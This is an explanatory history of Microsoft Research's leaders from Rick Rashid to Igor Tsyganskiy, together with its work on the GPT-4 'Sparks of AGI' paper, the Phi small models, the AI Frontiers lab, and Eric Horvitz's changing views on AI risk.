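# The leadership of Microsoft Research, from Rick Rashid to the AGI era

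## Who has led Microsoft Research since 1991, and how has the job changed?

Microsoft Research (MSR) is Microsoft's central research organisation. Founded in September 1991, it now has labs in North America, Europe, India and China. Its staff publish in the open scientific literature and pass some of their work on to product teams. Four people have led the whole organisation: Rick Rashid, Peter Lee (twice), Harry Shum and, since March 2026, Igor Tsyganskiy.

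MSR is separate from both Microsoft AI (MAI) and OpenAI. MAI is another division of Microsoft, led by Mustafa Suleyman, that builds the company's own large AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a different company in which Microsoft has invested since 2019. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who worked at MSR and briefly at MAI, contrasts the two divisions in *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026), describing MAI's philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Scaling means improving models by making them bigger and using more data and computing power. Langford left unhappy, so this is one side's account.

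A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions, write code and act as an agent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers define that threshold differently, and some disputes over MSR's work depend on which definition they use.

### Myhrvold's memo and the hiring of Rashid

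In early 1991 Nathan Myhrvold, who then ran advanced technology and business development at Microsoft, wrote Bill Gates a 21-page memo proposing a research lab. The timing was odd because IBM, AT&T and Xerox were cutting back their labs, and the common view was that long-term research belonged in universities and near-term research in product divisions. Microsoft Research has since released the memo, and Xconomy's *The Memo That Spawned Microsoft Research* examines it in detail.

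Myhrvold argued that Microsoft had grown by taking ideas that had succeeded on big computers and moving them to small ones. Most of those ideas had now been moved, and machines built on microprocessors were among the most powerful computers. Within a couple of years, he argued, the company's developers would need technology that did not yet exist, and sometimes they would need it exclusively. "This is really applied research," he wrote, and he expected it to reach products in two to five years rather than 10 or 20.

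The obvious objection was that Xerox had not profited from the graphical user interface its Palo Alto lab invented. Myhrvold replied that Xerox's general management had failed, and that the cost of research was small compared with the billion dollars the company had lost on mainframe computers. But he took the problem of technology transfer seriously. He thought transfers usually failed because researchers had built something no product team wanted, and that no process could make up for choosing the wrong topic.

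He also rejected scattering researchers through the company. The best researchers would not join a product group, he wrote, and product groups could not absorb people with longer deadlines and different goals. He proposed 30 people in the first year, 50 in the second and 60 in the third. They would work in groups of five to ten, under a director whose role would resemble that of a university computer science department chair.

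Gordon Bell, a computer designer who advised Myhrvold on the search, had Rashid at the top of his list by June 1991. Rashid was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and had led development of Mach, an operating-system kernel that later became part of macOS. In *The Meteoric Rise of Microsoft Research*, the oral history that Knies compiled, Rashid recalls taking the first approach as "kind of a joke" because Microsoft was a fairly small company that made PC software. He met Gates and liked what he heard, but declined. Myhrvold kept calling, and began referring to him inside Microsoft as Dr. No. Carnegie Mellon also wanted Rashid, as dean of its new school of computer science. On 31 August he turned down the deanship and agreed to lead the lab.

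Three language researchers from IBM (Karen Jensen, George Heidorn and Stephen Richardson) had already started work on 10 June. Richardson gives this date in his own recollection, which is better evidence than Xconomy's listing of the three as the first hires after Rashid. Other recruits came slowly. Dan Ling, a friend of Rashid's from Stanford who was also at IBM, took six months to persuade. When he arrived in March 1992, he had about half a dozen colleagues.

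### Open publication and the expansion of 1997

Rashid's first priority for the lab was to advance the state of the art, which he measured by publications and standing among academics. Moving technology into products came second. He ran the lab using practices he had learned at Carnegie Mellon. Researchers chose their own problems within their field, no field had a set budget, and they could publish without approval from Rashid or anyone else at Microsoft, according to a company profile, Microsoft (1999).

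The freedom to publish also helped MSR recruit. Ling told Knies that nobody thought of Microsoft as a research organisation, and that many senior people would not consider going there. Published papers were evidence of serious research that outsiders would accept. In 1996, with about a hundred staff, MSR supplied roughly a fifth of the papers at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, and Rashid and Myhrvold took that as the sign that the lab had succeeded.

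MSR shared its research openly but stayed close to the rest of the company. Rashid and Ling kept the lab in the middle of the Redmond campus, a short walk from the product groups, and hired software engineers to turn research into prototypes. Craig Mundie, while he was Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, asked MSR to share less because he worried that rivals were learning from it, as Xconomy's *The Future of Microsoft Research* (2013) recounts. Lee, by then in charge, seemed to disagree.

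In May 1997 Myhrvold wrote a second memo, proposing to expand research "by at least a factor of three". Xconomy's *Expansion of Microsoft Research* (2014) reproduces its three goals, which Myhrvold declined to rank: to create the premier software research institution in the world, to invent the critical technologies of early 21st-century computing, and to drive technology into Microsoft's products. He wanted most of the new posts to go to new fields, because he feared that enlarging the existing groups would push work into products too early. He called such premature use "Newtonization", after the handwriting recognition that Apple had rushed into its Newton handheld. For hard problems such as speech recognition he wanted a "plan B", a second team or senior hire pursuing a rival method.

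In the memo's last pages, Myhrvold was more cautious about speculative research than his background in physics might suggest. He proposed funding a couple of AI projects, one building on the lab's work in linguistics and perhaps one on modelling the brain. He wanted existing staff to follow quantum computing, and he would have skipped protein folding. He thought it was useful to talk to natural scientists, but wrote that "the biologist does not need to be on the payroll" (Xconomy quotes the passage at length). MSR later did hire natural scientists.

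MSR grew quickly, reaching 420 staff in Redmond, San Francisco, Cambridge and Beijing by June 1999, with a target of 600 for July 2000. Rashid's Microsoft biography credits him with an organisation of more than 850 researchers. Xconomy gives a figure of 1,100 for 2014, which includes both scientists and engineers.

### Did the research reach products?

Critics complained for years that Microsoft got too little for this money. Defenders usually respond by listing the lab's contributions. Asked in 1999, Rashid named the grammar checker in Office, a tool that finds the best layout for a database, and an optimisation method that he said had halved the memory Microsoft's programs used. Robert Buderi, Xconomy's founder and a historian of corporate research, thinks the critics are wrong on this point and adds Bing, Xbox and the company's cloud and speech products (Xconomy).

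Such lists show that some of MSR's research reached products, but they are weaker evidence against the complaint that its ideas missed the markets that mattered. Buderi saw work on phones, tablets and speech in MSR's labs that was well ahead of its time, then watched Apple and Google win those markets. He blames bad timing, poor execution and product groups that never committed to the work. He also could not name a truly major invention from MSR, though producing such inventions was the second of Myhrvold's goals.

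The grammar checker that shipped in Word 97 was only part of what its team had planned. Lucy Vanderwende, who worked on it, told Knies that the team had also wanted Word to store its analysis of every sentence inside the document, so that later programs could use the analysis for precise search or to extract facts. The larger plan failed because Word's file format was too complicated and changed too often between versions.

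### The succession from 2010 to 2026

By 2013, chief executive Steve Ballmer wanted research and products closer together. In a reorganisation that July, he moved Rashid to the operating systems group and told staff that Microsoft would improve how it involved MSR in product development. Xconomy's *Microsoft's Reboot* reports that Rashid presented the handover as his own choice and called his successors his "dream leadership" team.

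Lee had worked his way up to the job over three years. Microsoft (2010) announced him as managing director of the Redmond lab, reporting to Rashid. He came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and had earlier headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon. He next ran MSR's American operations, which had seven labs and more than 500 staff, according to the speaker notes for *MSRNE 5th Anniversary Symposium*, a talk by Chayes, Lee and Wing. In July 2013 he became head of MSR worldwide, as a corporate vice president under Eric Rudder, who led Microsoft's strategy and research group. Jeannette Wing, whom Microsoft (2012) had recruited to run the labs abroad, took over the core research labs and reported to Lee, according to the Seattle technology site GeekWire.

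Rudder oversaw Lee for only months. In mid-December 2013 Harry Shum replaced Rudder, becoming executive vice president for technology and research and reporting directly to the chief executive, according to a memo printed by GeekWire (2013). Shum had led the Beijing lab and then the engineering of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Under Shum, Lee set up MSR NExT (New Experiences and Technologies) to get research into use faster. Its early work included Skype's translation feature. Wing ran what Business Insider called the other half of MSR's daily operations. Shum was in effect the overall head of research from his appointment until 2020.

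In 2016 Microsoft went further and put MSR into a new AI and Research Group under Shum, alongside the product teams for Bing and the digital assistant Cortana. The group had over 5,000 employees, and MSR made up about a fifth of them, going by Xconomy's count from two years before. Callaham's *Microsoft forms new AI and Research Group* quotes Shum's announcement: "End-to-end innovation in AI will not come from isolated research labs alone." Shum argued that researchers needed to learn from products running at full scale. Myhrvold had kept researchers out of product groups in 1991 because he thought the two kinds of work would not mix, but Shum thought AI required combining them.

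Wing left for Columbia University in 2017, and Eric Horvitz became director of MSR's labs. Horvitz had joined as a researcher in 1993 and studies how machines can reason and make decisions under uncertainty. Shum left Microsoft in February 2020, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, took over his duties. The next month Horvitz became Microsoft's first chief scientific officer, a company-wide advisory role. Lee replaced him at MSR and continued to run the company's healthcare business (GeekWire).

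This history explains why sources disagree about when Lee took over. He became head of MSR worldwide in 2013, under Rudder and then Shum, and later ran it jointly with Wing. In March 2020 he took charge of "all of Microsoft Research", according to Business Insider's *Microsoft adds a chief scientific officer to its upper leadership* (2020). GeekWire's report on his successor dates his takeover to September 2022. He had been running the labs for two and a half years by then, so that date most likely marks his change of title from corporate vice president to president of Microsoft Research.

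Tsyganskiy succeeded Lee in March 2026 as executive vice president of MSR, and stayed on as global chief information security officer, responsible for protecting Microsoft's own systems (GeekWire). Rashid and Lee had been professors, and Shum had run a research lab. Tsyganskiy came from industry, where he had been chief technology officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, a product executive at Salesforce and head of an advanced technology group at SAP (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Lee became president of Microsoft Science, a post covering the physical, biological and medical sciences, which he said would cut his management duties and free him for technical work. He held it for about half a year. At the start of October, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that he was leaving the company. In *Microsoft’s departing science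 president plans to join Mercedes F1 team* (Herrera, 2026), he said he would advise the Mercedes Formula One team on AI.

| Period | Overall head | Title | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2013 | Rick Rashid | Director, later senior vice president and chief research officer | Nathan Myhrvold at first; Eric Rudder by 2013 |
| 2013 to mid-2010s | Peter Lee | Corporate vice president | Eric Rudder, then Harry Shum |
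| Mid-2010s to February 2020 | Harry Shum | Executive vice president | The chief executive |
| March 2020 to March 2026 | Peter Lee | Corporate vice president, then president | Kevin Scott, at least at first |
| Since March 2026 | Igor Tsyganskiy | Executive vice president and chief information security officer | Scott Guthrie, in the security post |

### The regional labs and AI for Science

Myhrvold had wanted labs abroad from the start, but Rashid resisted until the first lab had succeeded. They opened talks with Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, only after the SIGGRAPH success of 1996. The Cambridge lab opened in 1997 and the Beijing lab a year later. The mathematician Jennifer Chayes founded the New England lab in 2008 and the New York lab in 2012, and ran both until she left for Berkeley.

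| Lab | Heads, with the year each began |
|---|---|
| Asia (Beijing) | Kai-Fu Lee (1998), Ya-Qin Zhang (2000), Harry Shum (2004), Hsiao-Wuen Hon (2007), Lidong Zhou (2021) |
| Cambridge, England | Roger Needham (1997), Andrew Herbert (2003), Andrew Blake (2010), Christopher Bishop (2015) |
| New England and New York | Jennifer Chayes (2008 and 2012, both until 2020) |

Bishop, who trained as a physicist and wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, moved on in 2022 to set up AI for Science, a lab spread over several countries. Scientists often know the equations that govern a physical or chemical system but can solve them only slowly. The lab was founded on the idea that researchers can run the slow solver many times, train a neural network on the answers, and then use the network to predict new answers far faster. The lab built MatterGen, a model that proposes new crystals by starting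 from a random arrangement of atoms and refining it step by step towards a stable one with a chosen property. For a paper published in *Nature* in 2025, the team asked for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals, had one candidate made, and measured 169. That is fairly close for one sample, but the compound's novelty is more doubtful. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued later that year that it had been in the literature since 1972 and was also in the model's training data.

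### What changed in the job

Rashid ran a lab whose budget did not depend on any product division, and he judged it first by what other scientists thought of it. His successors have had to show usefulness sooner. When Tsyganskiy took over, he called foundational research essential and said it was "equally important" to turn breakthroughs into real-world impact. The head of MSR can also be less sure of keeping what the labs build. In September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, MSR's lab of about 50 people working on language models and agents, into Microsoft AI. Langford, one of the lab's founders, had understood the deal at MSR to be "do good work and good things happen", and he thinks the transfer broke it. He bases this on a single reorganisation, but it did take away the group MSR had formed to compete in language models.

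Microsoft Research is more than ten times the size that Myhrvold first planned, and Lee oversaw nine laboratories as president, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD*. Yet its leaders have increasingly held the job alongside another. Shum was also responsible for Bing and Cortana, and Lee for healthcare.

The rank of the head of Microsoft Research has risen and fallen. In the 1990s Rashid was a vice president who took critical problems to Myhrvold and, after Myhrvold went on leave in 1999, directly to Gates. In 2013 Lee was two levels below the chief executive. Tsyganskiy has the same grade Shum had, but he also oversees security for the whole company, and in that role he reports to Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud and AI group, according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft transfers a top cybersecurity exec*.

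## What did Microsoft Research do with large language models, from "Sparks of AGI" to the AI Frontiers lab?

In 2022 OpenAI gave some Microsoft researchers early access to GPT-4, the large language model it released the following March. Sébastien Bubeck, a former Princeton professor who led the Machine Learning Foundations group at MSR's Redmond lab, tested it with colleagues for several months. In March 2023 they published the results in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper of about 155 pages, and argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Microsoft was the first major technology company to release a paper making such a claim.

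MSR also trained its own small language models, called Phi, and in October 2023 it set up AI Frontiers to work on models and agents.

### What the "Sparks" team tested

The team had a text-only version of GPT-4 that was still in development. OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned it (trained it further on chosen examples) to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, according to a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times.

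"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. The statement described intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience. To cover most of these abilities, the team chose tasks that included writing, coding, mathematics, games and working out what other people believe.

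Researchers usually measure a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), which shares its name with the later lab, Bubeck said his team avoided benchmarks because they were too easy for GPT-4 and because its training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed, might have included the answers. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench test suite so that people could tell if a model had trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck's team instead made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online.

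In the best-known test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code, and it wrote a program that drew a crude but recognisable animal out of geometric shapes. He was fairly sure that no TikZ unicorn existed online. The researchers then altered the code heavily, deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. It had to find the code that drew the head and place a horn there at a sensible angle, which it did. Bubeck called this "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems", according to Eisenstein's *Nature* feature, *A test of artificial intelligence*.

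The second half of this test is better evidence than the first. A model might have copied the drawing from a web page, but the researchers had just changed the code, so it could not have copied the repair. Still, one repaired picture is weak support for the word "undeniable".

The team gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs. On the Amazon interview, it scored higher than 100% of the human users of the website that hosted the test. Bubeck thought a headline about Amazon hiring GPT-4 would be misleading. He said such interviews are designed for humans, so they do not test whether a candidate will remember one day's work the next.

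### Failures of planning

GPT-4 was much worse at tasks that required it to look ahead. It often got calculations such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 wrong when it answered at once. When the team told it to write out every step, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. "Sparks of AGI" attributes this to next-word prediction, which meant GPT-4 could plan only in the text it was writing.

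Bubeck's favourite example was a puzzle in which GPT-4 had to change one digit of an equation to alter the result in a specified way. A person would try several digits before answering, but GPT-4 named a digit more or less at random and then justified the mistake. It predicted each new word from the preceding text, which now included its wrong answer, so Bubeck said that the error in effect "becomes part of its truth". GPT-4 also failed to solve a Sudoku.

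He said in the podcast that GPT-4 also remembered nothing from one session to the next, and that nobody could easily teach it a new concept. For these reasons he accepted his interviewer's description of it as "lowercase" AGI.

### The critics and the authors' replies

The most damaging objection was that outsiders could not repeat the experiments. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". Without the training data, he argued, nobody could check whether GPT-4 had solved a new problem or had already seen something close to it. Bubeck's reason for rejecting benchmarks supports Marcus's argument, because undisclosed training data casts some doubt on invented tasks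 too.

Others objected to the informality of the tests. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that companies were using the research paper format for publicity. He pointed out that "Sparks of AGI" admitted in its introduction that its approach was subjective and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Bubeck defended the approach by saying that no existing test suited a system this general. He and Peter Lee, then head of MSR, said they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and had settled on "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination (Khaleej Times). Their explanation partly supports Sap's point about publicity.

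Marcus thought the claim too loose to test, and asked whether a pocket calculator might also count as an early yet incomplete AGI. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the source of the paper's definition, a 1994 newspaper editorial written to defend *The Bell Curve*, a book arguing that racial groups differ in inborn intelligence. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, Bender and Hanna (2025) recall that they told Bubeck about this, and that he and his co-authors quickly removed both the citation and the definition. This left the paper without a well-sourced account of AGI.

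### How later models bear on the claim

In 2023 Bubeck named a test that GPT-4 could not pass: proving theorems that people did not know how to prove. He thought it plausible, though not certain, that a later system would prove one, such as the Riemann hypothesis. AI has since proved theorems that people had not managed to prove, so Bubeck was right to expect rapid progress. But much stronger systems produced these proofs, so they cannot show that he was right about what GPT-4 was doing.

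How close GPT-4 came to AGI still depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as the standard and weights ten cognitive abilities equally. On that scale GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scores 57%. The paper lists long-term memory among the worst deficits, as Bubeck did. In early 2026, four researchers argued in a *Nature* commentary that current systems are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Philosophers disputed this in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin replied that an enormous look-up table could in principle give the same answers with no intelligence at all. Better models will not settle that argument, because it concerns whether behaviour alone is enough for intelligence.

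### Phi and "textbook-quality" data

After "Sparks", Bubeck wanted to study language models as physicists study matter. He compared GPT-4 to a waterfall, which is too messy to reveal how water freezes, and said the field needed small, controlled experiments. His colleagues Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had already built TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories for teaching English to neural networks. They found that a small network trained on better data could match a much larger one.

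Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to computer code in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. They argued that most code online is poor training material because it depends on other files, does nothing interesting or is badly explained. They set out to assemble training text that was clear, self-contained and balanced, like a good textbook.

1. They began with more than 35 million files and samples of Python, a programming language, containing over 35 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).
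2. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of the samples for their value to a student learning to code.
3. The team trained a simple classifier on those ratings and used it to filter the whole collection down to about 6 billion tokens.
4. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. Left alone, it would have repeated itself, so the researchers varied the topic and the intended reader.
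5. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 short exercises with solutions, and this time the researchers varied the names of the functions.

They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on the filtered code and the textbooks, which took eight processors less than four days. The model solved 29% of the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark on the first attempt. Seven more hours of training on the exercises produced phi-1, which solved 50.6%. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a better prompt. GPT-4 solved 67%.

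A smaller network trained on unfiltered code never scored above about 12% on HumanEval. Using filtered code raised its score to nearly 18% with less training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20%.

The comparison with StarCoder makes phi-1 look somewhat better than it should. Phi-1 was trained on text written by GPT-3.5 and text selected with help from GPT-4, and OpenAI had already spent heavily to train both models. Phi-1 also wrote only Python well, and it did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes.

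The team next extended the method to general language. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that its model, phi-1.5, came close to models with 7 billion parameters or more on nearly every benchmark. Phi-2 followed with 2.7 billion parameters. According to *Small but Significant* (2025), the model beat a version of Meta's Llama 2 almost five times its size on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects.

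The table gives scores from 2023 and 2024. They are history, and newer models have long overtaken them.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 2023 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion, used about eight times over | 50.6% on HumanEval |
| Phi-2 | 2023 | 2.7 billion | – | 56.7% on MMLU |
| Phi-3 (medium) | 2024 | 14 billion | – | 67.8% on HumanEval |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 82.6% on HumanEval |

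Phi-4 has the same number of parameters as the medium Phi-3 and nearly the same design, so its higher score came mostly from better data and training. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, explain why machine-written text can teach a model better than human text. A person may write the answer to a mathematics problem before the working, so a model learning to predict the next word has to produce the answer before the reasoning. In machine-written solutions, each step follows from the ones before.

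According to the "Phi-4 Technical Report", earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4, meaning they had learned to reproduce a bigger model's abilities. Phi-4 surpassed its teacher on some tests, scoring 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 50.6% for GPT-4o. But on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, it scored 3.0% against GPT-4o's 39.4%. Carefully prepared training data had made a small model good at working through problems but had not given it a large model's factual knowledge.

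Microsoft scaled up the Phi models over time, although Phi is sometimes taken as evidence against scaling and phi-1 did achieve a lot with few parameters and little training. Phi-4 has about ten times as many parameters as phi-1 and processed roughly 200 times as many tokens in training. In 2025 Microsoft added Phi-4-reasoning, which was trained to write out long chains of steps before answering.

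### Had the test questions leaked?

Such high scores from small models made people suspect that benchmark questions had got into the training data. Phi-1 was an obvious candidate because its biggest gain came from short Python exercises that looked a lot like HumanEval problems. GPT-3.5 had written the exercises, and it might have been trained on the benchmark.

Gunasekar and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They searched the exercises for any run of 13 words that also appeared in HumanEval and found four matches, all harmless. The search rules out wholesale copying but would miss a question GPT-3.5 had reworded.

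A separate team who had not seen the exercises then wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. "Textbooks Are All You Need" calls phi-1's score significantly higher, but a one-point gap on 50 problems does not support that. On HumanEval, phi-1 had led by 17 points. The two tests were marked differently, so the comparison is rough, but the lead had almost disappeared. Matching StarCoder was still impressive for so small a model.

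In the most informative check, the researchers removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem, about 40% of the total, and trained phi-1 again. The retrained model scored 45.1%, compared with StarCoder's 41.5%. The researchers also divided the HumanEval problems by whether phi-1's training exercises included anything similar. Under their narrowest definition of similarity, the original phi-1 solved 81.7% of the 71 problems that resembled an exercise, and StarCoder solved 57.7%. On the other 93, phi-1 solved 26.9% and StarCoder 29.0%.

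There is little sign that phi-1 had memorised the answers, but its advantage came almost entirely from problems like those it was trained on. Its HumanEval score overstated its ability on unfamiliar work.

The Phi-4 team ran a cleaner test, using American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting their training data. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, which is good evidence that its mathematical ability was real. Abdin and colleagues also used a stricter procedure for removing test questions from the data than the one used for earlier Phi models.

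Bubeck is a co-author of that report, which came out in December 2024, but he had left Microsoft for OpenAI in October. At OpenAI he has worked on using language models for mathematics and science, which is close to the test he had set for GPT-4's successors.

### The AI Frontiers lab

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, John Langford thought MSR's custom of letting researchers choose their own problems no longer worked for language models. He writes that one person with a clever idea could not move fast enough, or build comparison models strong enough to convince anyone the idea was worth pursuing. Langford and several colleagues organised AI Frontiers so that people would work on shared projects. He describes its management as neither top-down nor bottom-up, and recalls difficult disagreements and frequent shortages of computing power.

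Ece Kamar directed the lab. She was already an MSR researcher when "Sparks" appeared, and was more guarded about GPT-4 than Bubeck was, telling the New York Times that its humanlike behaviours were "not always consistent".

Much of the lab's work went into agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. AutoGen is open-source software for making several agents work together. A developer might have one agent write a program and another run it and report errors back, until the program works. Fara is a model that operates a computer for its user. It takes in an image of the screen, chooses a click or some typing, and repeats this with each new screen. In June 2026, the lab published a paper on training Fara's successor, Fara-1.5. The lab also built a simulated marketplace for studying how agents trade. Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024) lists Phi among the lab's past projects.

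Langford's colleagues in New York worked on the models themselves. One of their designs, the Full Bandwidth Transformer, feeds a model's internal results back into the model so it can do more with the same number of parameters.

### Two accounts of the move to Microsoft AI

Microsoft was trying to become less dependent on other companies' models when it moved the lab in September 2026. At the end of August, Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, had described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*. The lab's experience of training models and building agents was useful for this.

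The lab announced the move on 14 September. On its home page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, it called Microsoft AI "a natural fit" and promised to pursue the same goals there.

In an account published on 6 November, Langford writes that the lab is over. He accepts that merging two AI groups could make sense, and that each was ahead of the other in some areas. He also grants that bigger models predict better and that spending on size brings more predictable returns than spending on research. But he complains that MAI's leaders, who came from the start-up Inflection, had given up on research altogether. He writes that a division devoted to scaling puts most of its effort into data, which was far from what his group did. That objection fits the New York work better than Phi, which was largely a project about data.

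Langford argues that research would pay for itself. He thinks experiments by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, show a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer matching a model twice its size. If so, the method could roughly halve the cost of training and running models. His own paper reports a smaller gain, with models that matched or nearly matched standard ones trained on about 50% more tokens, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). Those models had one billion parameters, and improvements at that size can shrink as models grow. MAI's leaders could reasonably have wanted more evidence, though Langford says he could not get them even to consider such ideas seriously.

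The two accounts are partly compatible, because a lab can keep its name and projects after its founders leave. EconoTimes notes that Langford does not specify whether "over" refers to the lab itself or to its founding team. The lab's announcement came almost two months before his post, so it was not a response to his criticisms.

Kamar's position is unclear. In mid-November the lab's page still listed her as corporate vice president and lab director. Langford writes that every other founding leader seems to have reached a conclusion similar to his, but he names nobody and does not say outright that they have all left.

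He considered returning to MSR but decided against it. He had failed to get his work used from inside the division that builds Microsoft's models, and he thought he had even less chance from outside it. He expects MSR to lose more groups this way until its leaders, now under Tsyganskiy, organise to prevent it.

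## What have Eric Horvitz and Peter Lee said and done about the risks of AI?

In 2009 Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, co-chaired a panel of AI researchers who doubted that people would lose control of AI. In 2023 he signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in 2026 he warned that time to understand AI was running short. Peter Lee has written mostly about medicine, where he expects AI to do a lot of good and has documented some of its mistakes.

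### The Asilomar panel of 2009

Horvitz was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) from 2007 to 2009. He commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Its members talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

They chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The biologists were in a hurry because their field was moving fast and had recently paused some experiments. By contrast, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

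One of the panel's three subgroups examined the pace of AI and fears of losing control of it. It considered an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. Panellists were sceptical about this and about a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was.

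Another subgroup looked at nearer-term problems, including privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminal use. It warned that future malware might learn about its victims over long periods and then act against them in secret. The chairs knew of no such attacks at the time.

The subgroup on ethics and law raised two questions that are now practical ones. It asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly, unforeseen damage, and what would happen when machines seemed to care about people but had no feelings.

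Critics who took the intelligence explosion seriously complained, with some reason, that the panel had published nothing to justify its scepticism. The interim report recommends explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable, but it never gives the explanation. It also recommends telling people that radical outcomes were unlikely, even though some panellists thought the field still had to work out what those outcomes were.

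Selman later said more frankly, in *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel saw a need for careful study but no great urgency, and felt that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. He added that many AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had started to work. If so, the panel saw little urgency largely because AI was advancing slowly in 2009.

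### How Horvitz's view of losing control changed

In January 2015, Horvitz was still confident that people would not lose control of AI. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," he said, according to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. He expected people to be "very proactive" in how they used AI systems. A month earlier, the physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

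Horvitz did accept that AI endangered privacy, because it could infer more and more about people by combining their data. He thought AI could also help protect it. A service might work out which data it needed most and promise each user that the chance of anyone looking at a given query was one in 10,000.

Despite his confidence, he argued in a radio interview that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was worth studying even if a loss of control seemed unlikely, because the harm would be so great. His later position was therefore less of a reversal than the 2015 headline suggests.

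In 2023 Horvitz signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Selman and two other members of the 2009 panel, David McAllester and Sheila McIlraith, also signed. Other signatories with links to Microsoft were Bill Gates, Kevin Scott, the former Beijing lab head Ya-Qin Zhang and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then at Inflection. Horvitz's signature shows that he no longer thought the subject belonged mainly to futurists and novelists, but not that he had come to expect a catastrophe, since the statement gives no probability.

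In August 2022, Horvitz studied an early version of GPT-4 and was concerned enough by its behaviour to seek permission to show the confidential model to experts in other fields. Their essays became the *AI Anthology*, as Horvitz recalls in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024).

The essay is mainly about how poorly scientists understand such models. Horvitz had helped build an earlier kind of AI based on probability theory and utility theory, a mathematical account of how to choose between uncertain outcomes. Researchers could say what each part of those systems meant. With neural networks, he writes, they have to run experiments on a finished system, much as biologists study a nervous system. He told Masters of Scale, an interview programme, that he and many colleagues were surprised by how powerful deep networks had become.

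Horvitz lists the recognised risks as threats to trustworthy information, biosecurity, fairness, reliability, privacy and security. He adds slower effects on jobs, education, the arts and people's sense of agency. He does not name loss of control, although he had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. That same spring, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Now, Later, and Lasting* that the next several decades may be a turning point for humanity, comparable to the industrial revolution.

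### Regulation and responsibility

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, which the Trump administration supported. Horvitz told an AAAI meeting that regulation "can speed us up done properly," and that scientists should explain to governments how guidance and controls help a field to advance.

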